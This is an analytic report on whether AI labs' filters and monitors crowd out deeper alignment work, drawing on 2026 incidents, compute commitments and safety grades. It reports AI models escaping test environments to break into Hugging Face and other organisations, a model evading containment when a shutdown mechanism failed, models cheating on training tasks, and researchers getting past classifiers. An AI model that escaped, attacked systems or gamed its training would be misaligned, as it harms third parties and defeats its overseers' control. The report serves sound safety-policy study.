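In this case, much of the disruption seems to have fallen on capability research. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources toward safety. This is evidence against displacement, but it covers only a few weeks after an embarrassing incident, when a company would be especially keen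 to look careful.

Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million, about what Anthropic spends on compute every one to three hours. The delays probably cost OpenAI more than the investigation did.

Labs can also free up compute for safety research by giving customers less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe but limits how much service customers can lose and how late new capabilities can arrive. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent when development runs at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51 percent. If it is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14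 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

The better source of compute depends on how much customers would gain once the lab finished developing the technology. If they would gain a lot, delaying capability research would hold back a large benefit, so it is better to take the compute from today's customers. If they would gain less, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well.

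In Gan's model, the safety budget can grow, unlike in the earlier example of a lab with ten units to spend. But the model has only one kind of safety research, so it can't show whether a lab would use the extra compute for filters or for alignment. Compute is also easier to reassign than people, since chips can switch from answering customers' questions to running safety experiments, but few of the staff who deal with customers could design such experiments.

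### The compute OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI had made a very different commitment with the same percentage in July 2023, when it promised to spend, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on *superalignment*, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the new team. This was structural safety work, and the promise was unusually specific for the industry.

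Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Later that year, OpenAI told US senators that the 20 percent commitment applied to safety work across the company, not to one team.

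On that broader reading, compute for filters and monitors might count toward the 20 percent, and OpenAI could keep its promise without doing much alignment research. The original wording also set no schedule, so the company could have put off using most of the compute until the fourth year.

The promise also shrank relative to OpenAI's total compute as the company grew, because it covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year (You). After three years of such growth, a fifth of the original annual spending is less than 1 percent of the current amount. This comparison is rough because the "secured" compute may have included chips due to arrive later. A lab that wants its commitment to keep pace with its growth should promise a share of the compute it has each year.

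This is the clearest case here of a lab failing to fund structural work it had publicly promised, but it is not good evidence of displacement. Leike blamed the lab's focus on products, and nobody involved seems to have argued that better filters had made the research unnecessary. If managers refused the team's requests for chips, a lack of projects wasn't the main obstacle.

### Counting people and papers

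Staff numbers could include some of the work that compute figures leave out. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on "a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred. She likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to what companies spend on making their systems more powerful.

Olson calls this a rough estimate, and it's hard to make a better one from outside the labs. Someone who protects a model from thieves may have an ordinary security job title, and many engineers work on safety for part of the week. A total for "safety-oriented" roles could also hide displacement, because it would stay the same if a lab moved ten people from alignment research to building filters.

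Publications are easier to count. One online analysis covered 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, with the latest from 2025. A language model classified each one as safety work or not from its title. The analyst estimated that the share of safety work had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fallen at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

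Readers quickly found problems with the count. It had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, and one reader listed more than a dozen missing posts. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its publications. The most damaging objection was that labs rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. A lab that became more secretive about its capability research would therefore raise its safety share even if it did no more safety research.

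The analyst had acknowledged from the start that publications were a doubtful measure of actual effort, and agreed to include the missing posts in a new version. The count also treated a short post the same as a year-long project. Anthropic's apparent decline is weak evidence because, as the analyst acknowledged, it could come from the company's product teams writing more posts.

### The AI Safety Index

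The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do about safety instead of what they spend. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July 2026. That edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

The institute collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each area against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute publishes only the average grades and keeps individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

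| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | F |

The index's existential safety grade covers a company's technical safety research, internal monitoring and control, support for outside researchers, and strategy for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The index's summary says no company scored above a C− in this category, but the highest grade for it in the score table is a D+.

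Every company scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety. Anthropic got a B+ (3.3 points) for the first and a D+ (1.3) for the second, a gap of 2 points on the US grade scale that the institute uses. OpenAI's gap was 1.4 points. This pattern is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of rewards, which predicts that companies will put more effort into safety that outsiders can see.

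A simpler explanation is that the two tasks differ in difficulty. A company can take just an afternoon to publish the instructions it gives its chatbot, but nobody yet knows how to make a system much smarter than people reliably safe. When experts grade both against absolute standards, the harder task will get the lower grade even if a company puts far more work into it. Some of the credit for information sharing is also easy to earn, since one indicator is whether a company took part in the institute's own survey.

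The existential safety grade also doesn't measure structural work alone. It covers internal monitoring, and the index mentions Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters, as a constructive attempt in this area. The reviewers judged such attempts "entirely inadequate", and questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning because "detection is not prevention". A lab could therefore get a low grade for relying on partial safeguards, for doing poor alignment research, or for doing good research on a problem the reviewers think it has little hope of solving in time.

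Comparing companies gives a different impression from comparing grades within one company. The three companies that did best at information sharing also did best at existential safety, where the other six all got an F. If visible measures usually replaced deeper work, some companies with excellent disclosure might do especially badly on existential safety. But a company whose leaders worry about AI probably does more of both, so this pattern is only weak evidence that the two kinds of work support each other.

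Changes over time would be more informative, and the institute keeps most of its indicators the same between editions. Since the winter 2025 edition, OpenAI has taken the lead in risk assessment, helped by a broader set of tests, while its overall grade has fallen from C+ to C. That looks a little like testing replacing other safety work, but the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and either could have lowered the overall grade without any change in OpenAI's research.

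### Other reasons for low spending

These figures make it plausible that labs invest too little in structural safety work, but they don't show that partial safeguards are the cause. At least three other explanations fit the figures about as well.

Competition is the most obvious alternative explanation, since it would limit alignment research even without filters. The index reports that four leading companies have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some made theirs conditional on what competitors do. Leike's complaint about products also points to commercial pressure.

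If researchers lack good projects, extra compute won't help much, and a lab might sensibly spend it on filters until someone has a better idea. The 2024 reports from OpenAI are evidence against a shortage of projects on that team, but they are old and cover only one lab. A lab might also spend heavily and still earn a D+ because the work is difficult and its research hasn't succeeded.

A lab's internal records could help to separate these explanations, provided they covered several years.

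| Explanation | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|
| Displacement | Structural work falls below its earlier trend soon after a filter or monitor arrives, mainly for the dangers that the safeguard covers |
| Competition | Structural work suffers when a rival gets ahead, whether or not the lab has a new safeguard |
| Too few good projects | Safety teams leave compute unused, and managers rarely have to refuse a promising proposal |
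| Difficulty | Spending and staff increase, but the research makes little progress |

The lab would need separate monthly records of the money, staff time and compute it spent on partial safeguards, structural work and capability research. It would also need to record when each safeguard began and which safety proposals managers refused, since a budget alone doesn't show whether a team was refused funding or never asked for it.

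Part of such a record may come from efforts to slow AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the purpose and chip hours of every computing job, then publish totals by category. Their example log lists monitoring separately from research, which is one of the distinctions needed to test for displacement. They think robust audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to verify a slowdown, but safety research could be such a small category that a large cut to it would go unnoticed.

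Companies would also have a reason to relabel their work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies do this. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss capability research under another label. That is sensible for slowing AI down, but it could make safety research look smaller than it is. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. Such work matters for measuring displacement, because an alignment team could lose half its researchers while the lab's compute use barely changed.

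Even with good records, a growing budget can hide displacement. Suppose a lab increases its compute from 100 units to 400 in a year and installs a new monitor partway through. The share for structural safety work falls from 6 to 5 percent, but the amount rises from 6 units to 20. If the share would have stayed at 6 percent without the monitor, the work would have received 24 units. In that case, the monitor displaced 4 units of structural work, even though the compute for that work more than tripled.

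The 24 is hard to estimate. Comparing the lab with one that has no monitor could mislead, because labs tend to add safeguards when their models become more dangerous, and that danger may also lead them to do more research. A comparison within one lab might work better. If a lab introduced a filter for biological weapons several months before one for hacking, researchers could check whether structural work on biological dangers slowed during those months while the work on hacking continued as before.

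## How safeguards have affected release, pausing and internal use

Nobody outside the labs has records that detailed, but a lab's decisions can also show what a safeguard changed. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to explain several such decisions in public, often because something had gone wrong.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic said in April that it would not widen access to models like Claude Mythos Preview until it had stronger safeguards. In June it released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, while the vetted organizations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards against hacking. The two differ only in their safeguards, so the public release depended directly on them.

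Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers passed requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Before the release, the company invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test.

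The release was risk compensation, but it was also the purpose of the safeguards. Anthropic made the filters stricter than it would have liked so that it could release the model sooner. A lab that had become careless would have had little reason to annoy its customers by blocking harmless requests.

The release probably increased the risk of misuse. If it let a thousand times as many people use the model, and each was as likely to misuse it as a vetted user, the classifiers would have to stop 99.9 percent of misuse to keep the total from rising. The public is presumably less trustworthy than the vetted security teams, so the classifiers would have to stop even more. But the risk from those teams was tiny, so even a large multiple of it could be small. Even an offset far above 100 percent could be worth accepting if the remaining harm is small compared with the benefits of the release.

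Restricting the model also carried risks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a report that members of a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it and kept using it, though not for hacking.

It's also uncertain what Anthropic would have done if the classifiers had performed worse than it hoped. Its April statement suggests that the model would have stayed restricted. But in February the company had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. If it would eventually have released the model anyway, the classifiers reduced the harm from that release.

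Three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

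The filter became stricter in its first month, after a government intervened. Over time, commercial pressure is likely to loosen it. Fortune (2026) noted that some users had complained about Anthropic's filters blocking harmless requests, and the company wants to narrow them as soon as it can. Anthropic can do so without losing any safety if the classifiers get better at telling attackers from programmers. But narrowing the filters merely because nothing bad has happened would be a second round of risk compensation, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than a product launch.

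In the month before the launch, Anthropic also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its classifier safeguards by transferring staff from other teams, which it didn't name. If those people had been studying alignment, this would be the crowding out that critics fear, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that many came from elsewhere. That spring, some researchers who had been training new models moved to safeguards and security, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. At least some of the staff time therefore came from capability research and product development.

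### Protection for customers but not in tests

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during similar tests.

In both cases, the models ran without protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI (2026) said it had "intentionally not enabled" them because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that its models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the tested models did.

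Testing models without filters makes sense because a filter would hide the ability that the lab is trying to measure, and a lab that underestimates a model may choose safeguards that are too weak. But with the filters off, safety depends mostly on isolating the test environment. Anthropic's isolation failed because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, which left the models connected to the internet although they had been told they weren't. Anthropic found six such break-ins or attempts among 141,006 test runs. It later acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense".

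One partial safeguard may have crowded out another here, if confidence in the isolated environment made live monitoring seem unnecessary. Neither company has said that this happened. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and major training runs because it considered them the most dangerous. On that account, the gap came from misjudging where the danger was, which a lab can do without being reassured by any particular safeguard.

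OpenAI later estimated how much the missing protections would have helped. In a test it built after the incident, running models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack the systems around them more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

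These figures support the view that partial safeguards are worth having, but they also show that a public product can reveal little about the model underneath. If a model attacked its surroundings in one test out of 100, a hundredfold reduction would leave one attack in 10,000 tests. Someone who had seen only the protected version might conclude that researchers had nearly solved the problem.

OpenAI had some warnings and didn't act on them in time, so better detection would not have been enough. An internal team noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Afterward, OpenAI made it a rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can quickly rule out a serious alarm. In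 Kroll and colleagues' terms, people could raise a concern, but nobody had agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive.

Anthropic had less warning. Its earliest incident happened in April, and it began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. A letter from U.S. Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. Anthropic had monitored some risky tests in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterward.

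One of the three Claude models involved was Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5. Anthropic rated its misaligned behavior as low at release. The company first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it later also identified two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

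The public was therefore relying on Fable 5's filters more heavily than Anthropic realized in June. The company had presented the filters mainly as protection against malicious users, but they could also block some of the model's own misconduct. This is a benefit, but it also means a lab could sell a model with a serious fault for months without its customers seeing any sign of it.

The gap extended beyond hacking tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off in contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models for eleven months, until April 2026. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, said at a briefing in September that the safety tests labs publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In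 July, before either company disclosed a break-in, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before employees used a model widely, rather than afterward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory offers one explanation, since customers and journalists can see a filter on a public chatbot but not the protections around a private test. A more innocent explanation is that labs saw customer misuse as the main danger and hadn't noticed how quickly the danger from their own tests was growing. Both companies extended their protections soon after the incidents became public. We would need to know whether a lab also fixes such gaps when nobody outside has heard of them to tell which explanation is right.

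Monitoring can also make a lab more willing to use a model internally. After one of its models took misaligned actions, OpenAI returned it to internal use with new monitoring. When OpenAI replayed a few of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. The decision resembles the Fable 5 release, except that the people accepting the added risk worked for the lab.

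### Weaker promises to pause

A lab could rely less on filters and monitors by promising to halt development when they aren't good enough. Such promises were once normal, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that labs' safety frameworks shared. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks generally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns.

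Anthropic has explained its decision most fully. Under its original policy, the company would add specified safeguards or pause if a model reached a certain level of danger. The February 2026 version removed the commitment to pause. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said it couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the policy had put the company under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could require a very costly slowdown, though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

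Some of the other companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals would take effect only if several leading companies in different countries stopped together on terms everyone could verify.

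The labs say they weakened their pledges because of competition, and none of the reasons they give is that better filters had made pausing unnecessary. The change would count as displacement only if the labs would have kept their pledges without their partial safeguards.

Karnofsky's argument suggests one way a partial safeguard could help. A lab that must either deny that its model is dangerous or accept a ruinous pause has a strong reason to deny the danger. A filter good enough to permit a release weakens that reason. In June, for example, Anthropic could say openly that Fable 5 might cause serious damage without safeguards and still put it on sale. But a lab that relies on a filter this way has a reason to exaggerate how good it is.

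### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even when a framework requires safeguards, people can disagree about which ones it requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't deploy a model with "High" dangerous abilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for hacking. Gallagher, whose organization, the Midas Project, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, argues that this rating should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

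OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the misalignment safeguards were meant to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability the company had no robust way to test. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

On OpenAI's reading, it could release GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that was dangerously good at hacking, and delay safeguards against the model's own misconduct until there was a better test of autonomy. This comes close to substituting safeguards against malicious users for safeguards against misalignment. But nothing suggests that OpenAI would have added the misalignment safeguards if it had lacked the others, so the case doesn't demonstrate displacement. Five months later, other OpenAI models spent days on the Hugging Face break-in. That makes the lack of a good autonomy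 test look more serious, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe.

No independent party could settle the question before the release. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Other executives can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the executives' power to overrule the group.

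Gallagher describes similar trouble at other labs. In February, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a difficult reasoning test. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said the earlier model's evaluations applied, then said it had done additional tests. Boeing also relied on the safety record of an earlier version, but Google, unlike Boeing, said it had tested the new one too. Elon Musk's xAI had a rule against deploying models that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a particular test. A week after publishing the rule, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and said the rule didn't apply to coding models. A later model scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

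Frameworks can still restrain a lab. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the higher "Critical" level. In August the company thought its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level for hacking, and it kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating in September and set out stronger safeguards for release. Astra models are now public. The case followed much the same course as Mythos and Fable 5, with the lab holding the model back, building safeguards and then releasing it.

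### What the labs did after the incidents

OpenAI responded to failures with both monitoring and structural work, whereas one might expect only more filters if partial safeguards generally displaced such work. The added monitoring was extensive and used a noticeable amount of computing power. The company also moved staff to alignment and security, and tried to correct some of the causes it had found. Its investigators had learned that some training had rewarded models for cheating, and that models rarely gave up on tests that seemed impossible. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust unauthorized instructions from other AI agents.

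These measures didn't prevent another failure. On September 20, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, and a shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI's next changes went further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that a lab should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

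By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and cut off live internet access during frontier training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The paper describes a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release.

Anthropic's response also included further partial safeguards. It built a classifier that ends a test and alerts a person if a model tries to escape, and it paused its hacking tests while it put this and other protections in place. It also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Constantin, the company had said in mid-August that it didn't need to slow down, so it showed somewhat more restraint that month than its public position suggested.

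However, much of Anthropic's deeper work came before the incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after finding signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it paused changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or tasks that rewarded cheating.

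| Measure | Lab | Timing | Kind of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing training environments | Anthropic | From April | Structural |
| Moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Anthropic | From April | Mostly structural |
| A classifier that stops a test if a model tries to escape | Anthropic | After the July disclosures | Partial |
| Wider monitoring of training and tests | OpenAI | After the July disclosures | Partial |
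| Training models to stop safely instead of cheating | OpenAI | Accelerated after the July disclosures | Structural |
| No live internet access in frontier training | OpenAI | By November | Between the two |
| Required review before staff use and release | OpenAI | By November | Structural if reviewers can refuse |

An Anthropic experiment suggests why the repairs mattered. The company trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. A filter might have blocked the attacks, but better training environments made the model less inclined to attempt them.

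OpenAI's record is fairly good evidence that the failure of a partial safeguard can prompt deeper investment, because the changes came soon afterward and the company named the incident as a reason. It isn't conclusive, because the Astra results arrived at about the same time, the press and Congress were paying close attention, and OpenAI hasn't published what it spent. Anthropic's record is better evidence against crowding out. The company was repairing its training and security in the same months that it was building Fable 5's classifiers, and it started because its models and its use of agents were becoming more dangerous, not because a filter had failed. But the effort was partly temporary, since most of the reassigned teams had met their goals by early summer. The company had also overlooked the outside tests in which the incidents occurred.

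Critics can argue from OpenAI's response that safeguards crowd out deeper safety work by making it seem less urgent. The company could have moved people to alignment and security in May, when a team first noticed something wrong, but it made the larger changes only after the break-in. If a visible failure makes structural work urgent, a filter that prevents visible failures could make that work look optional. The events of 2026 support only half of this argument, because they show OpenAI doing more after a failure but don't show it doing less after a success. A year without a visible failure would be a better test of whether the labs keep the new training methods, reviews and powers to halt a run, or return the staff to product work.

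### The reasons for a low risk

After a year in which nothing goes wrong, a lab could also be mistaken about why. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low". Such a risk can be low because the lab's safeguards and alignment training work, or only because its models aren't yet capable of causing a catastrophe.

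It matters why a model's risk is low, because limited capabilities protect people only until a more capable model arrives. A lab may feel entitled to build that model if it believes its safeguards are keeping risk low, but it should want better safeguards or alignment first if it believes the low risk comes from the current model's limits. If Anthropic overestimated its safeguards, it would resemble the overconfident lab that takes more risk than it realizes in the variation on Trammell's model.

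Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, and the lab may not know either. Anthropic has the best grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index, yet its audits had not detected the misalignment that its models showed in the incidents it disclosed in July.

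## How to tell layered defense from substitution

A new safeguard adds protection only by stopping harms the others would miss. Three layers that each miss 10 percent of harms together miss only 0.1 percent if their failures are unrelated. But if a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a language that nobody used in testing, that cause alone lets 1 percent of harms past every layer. Unrelated failures bring the total to about 1.1 percent. Engineers use the term *common-cause failure* when one fault or condition defeats several protections at once.

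| Share of each layer's failures with one common cause | Missed by three layers | Missed by six layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

When a tenth of the failures share a cause, adding three more layers of the same kind to the original three barely helps. Fixing the shared cause would bring the original three layers' combined failure rate below 0.1 percent.

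Layers of defense can fail together for ordinary reasons. In the hacking tests that went wrong at Anthropic in 2026, the models ran without the usual classifiers or monitoring, so two layers were missing at once.

A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Suppose the existing protection misses 10 percent of harms. Adding a filter that misses only 5 percent, all of which the existing protection also misses, reduces the share that gets past both to 5 percent. Adding a filter that misses 30 percent, but for unrelated reasons, reduces it to 3 percent.

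### Alignment techniques that fail together

Structural work can have shared weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for them in seven alignment techniques:

- **Human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback.** Another AI system does the rating, using written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization.** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
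- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined results to train a stronger system.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it.
- **Scientist AI.** This proposed system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

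They then considered seven conditions that might defeat these techniques.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, perhaps debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, iterated amplification, representation engineering |
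| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behavior in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

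Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization share five of the seven weaknesses. They are also cheap, because they fit the way labs already train models. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid several of those weaknesses but would cost much more. If the cheap methods crowd out the expensive ones, a lab loses the protection most likely to work when the cheap methods fail. This is a better argument for critics to make than that cheap methods are unreliable.

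Debate and representation engineering seem like a good pair to combine, since only the last condition threatens both. Dung and Mai want more research on combining the two, though they know of no demonstration of debate in a state-of-the-art model.

They left monitoring and safety tests out of the comparison but thought them promising additions, because these methods work so differently from training. An output filter could therefore add more to a lab's alignment training than another training method would. The advantage shrinks if the filter is an AI model trained in the same way as the model it checks, since the two may share blind spots.

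Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory, and it rests on reasoning instead of measurements. Two techniques can also share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. The comparison therefore doesn't provide a common-cause percentage for the calculation above.

### Two safeguards tested separately and together

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how two safeguards combine in open-weight models that were meant to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. The first safeguard was filtering the training data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main training set. The second was circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

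The researchers trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested two safeguards, first separately and then together. The two did about equally well in ordinary tests, but different attacks defeated each one.

| Attack | Data removal alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model on dangerous text | Resists 10,000 steps | Soon fails | Resists |
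| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Retraining the model, then giving it the passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Even retraining on harmless encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking. Data removal withstood that retraining, but a model that had never learned a dangerous fact could still use it if someone supplied it. Combining the two worked best overall because each safeguard covered a gap in the other.

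The last attack probably works because retraining removes the circuit breaking and the passage then supplies the missing knowledge. Testing only one attack at a time would have made the combination look much stronger than it is. The calculation with three layers treats harms as random, but an attacker looks for a sequence of steps that defeats every layer. A lab that claims to have layered defenses should therefore test them against attacks designed for the whole combination.

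A company that keeps its model on its own servers can stop customers from retraining it freely, so a fairly simple access rule would block half of the combined attack.

Adding a layer can do harm even when nobody reduces effort on other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about biology as a further layer. This gave no clear additional protection and often raised the models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at guessing the test answers.

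In one study, removing data used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, so addressing the causes of a risk doesn't always take much computation. But a lab has to remove the data before training and can't add this safeguard to a finished model shortly before a release.

### How backups change people's behavior

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that nuclear facilities could become less secure by posting more guards. Guards may pay less attention when they expect someone else to notice an intruder, a problem he called social shirking. Managers who feel well protected may overcompensate by accepting more danger. And each additional guard is another person who might be a thief or a saboteur.

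The space shuttle Challenger shows how a backup can encourage overconfidence. Each joint in its booster rockets had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. NASA formally stopped classifying the second seal as a reliable backup in 1982, but some managers and engineers continued to count on it. On the morning of the launch in 1986, the cold stiffened both seals.

Something similar could happen at a lab where one team filters a model's answers, another monitors accounts and a third reviews releases. Each team might let a doubtful case through, expecting the others to catch it. The overcompensation Sagan describes is close to risk compensation, and the shirking he describes is a kind of crowding out that can occur even if budgets stay the same.

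Shirking has to be fairly bad before it cancels the benefit of extra reviewers. If one careful reviewer misses 10 percent of dangerous cases, three reviewers who each relax and miss 30 percent would together miss only 2.7 percent, provided their mistakes are unrelated. They would do worse than the single reviewer only if each missed more than 46 percent. That threshold is lower if they all relax about the same cases, perhaps because they all trust the same dashboard.

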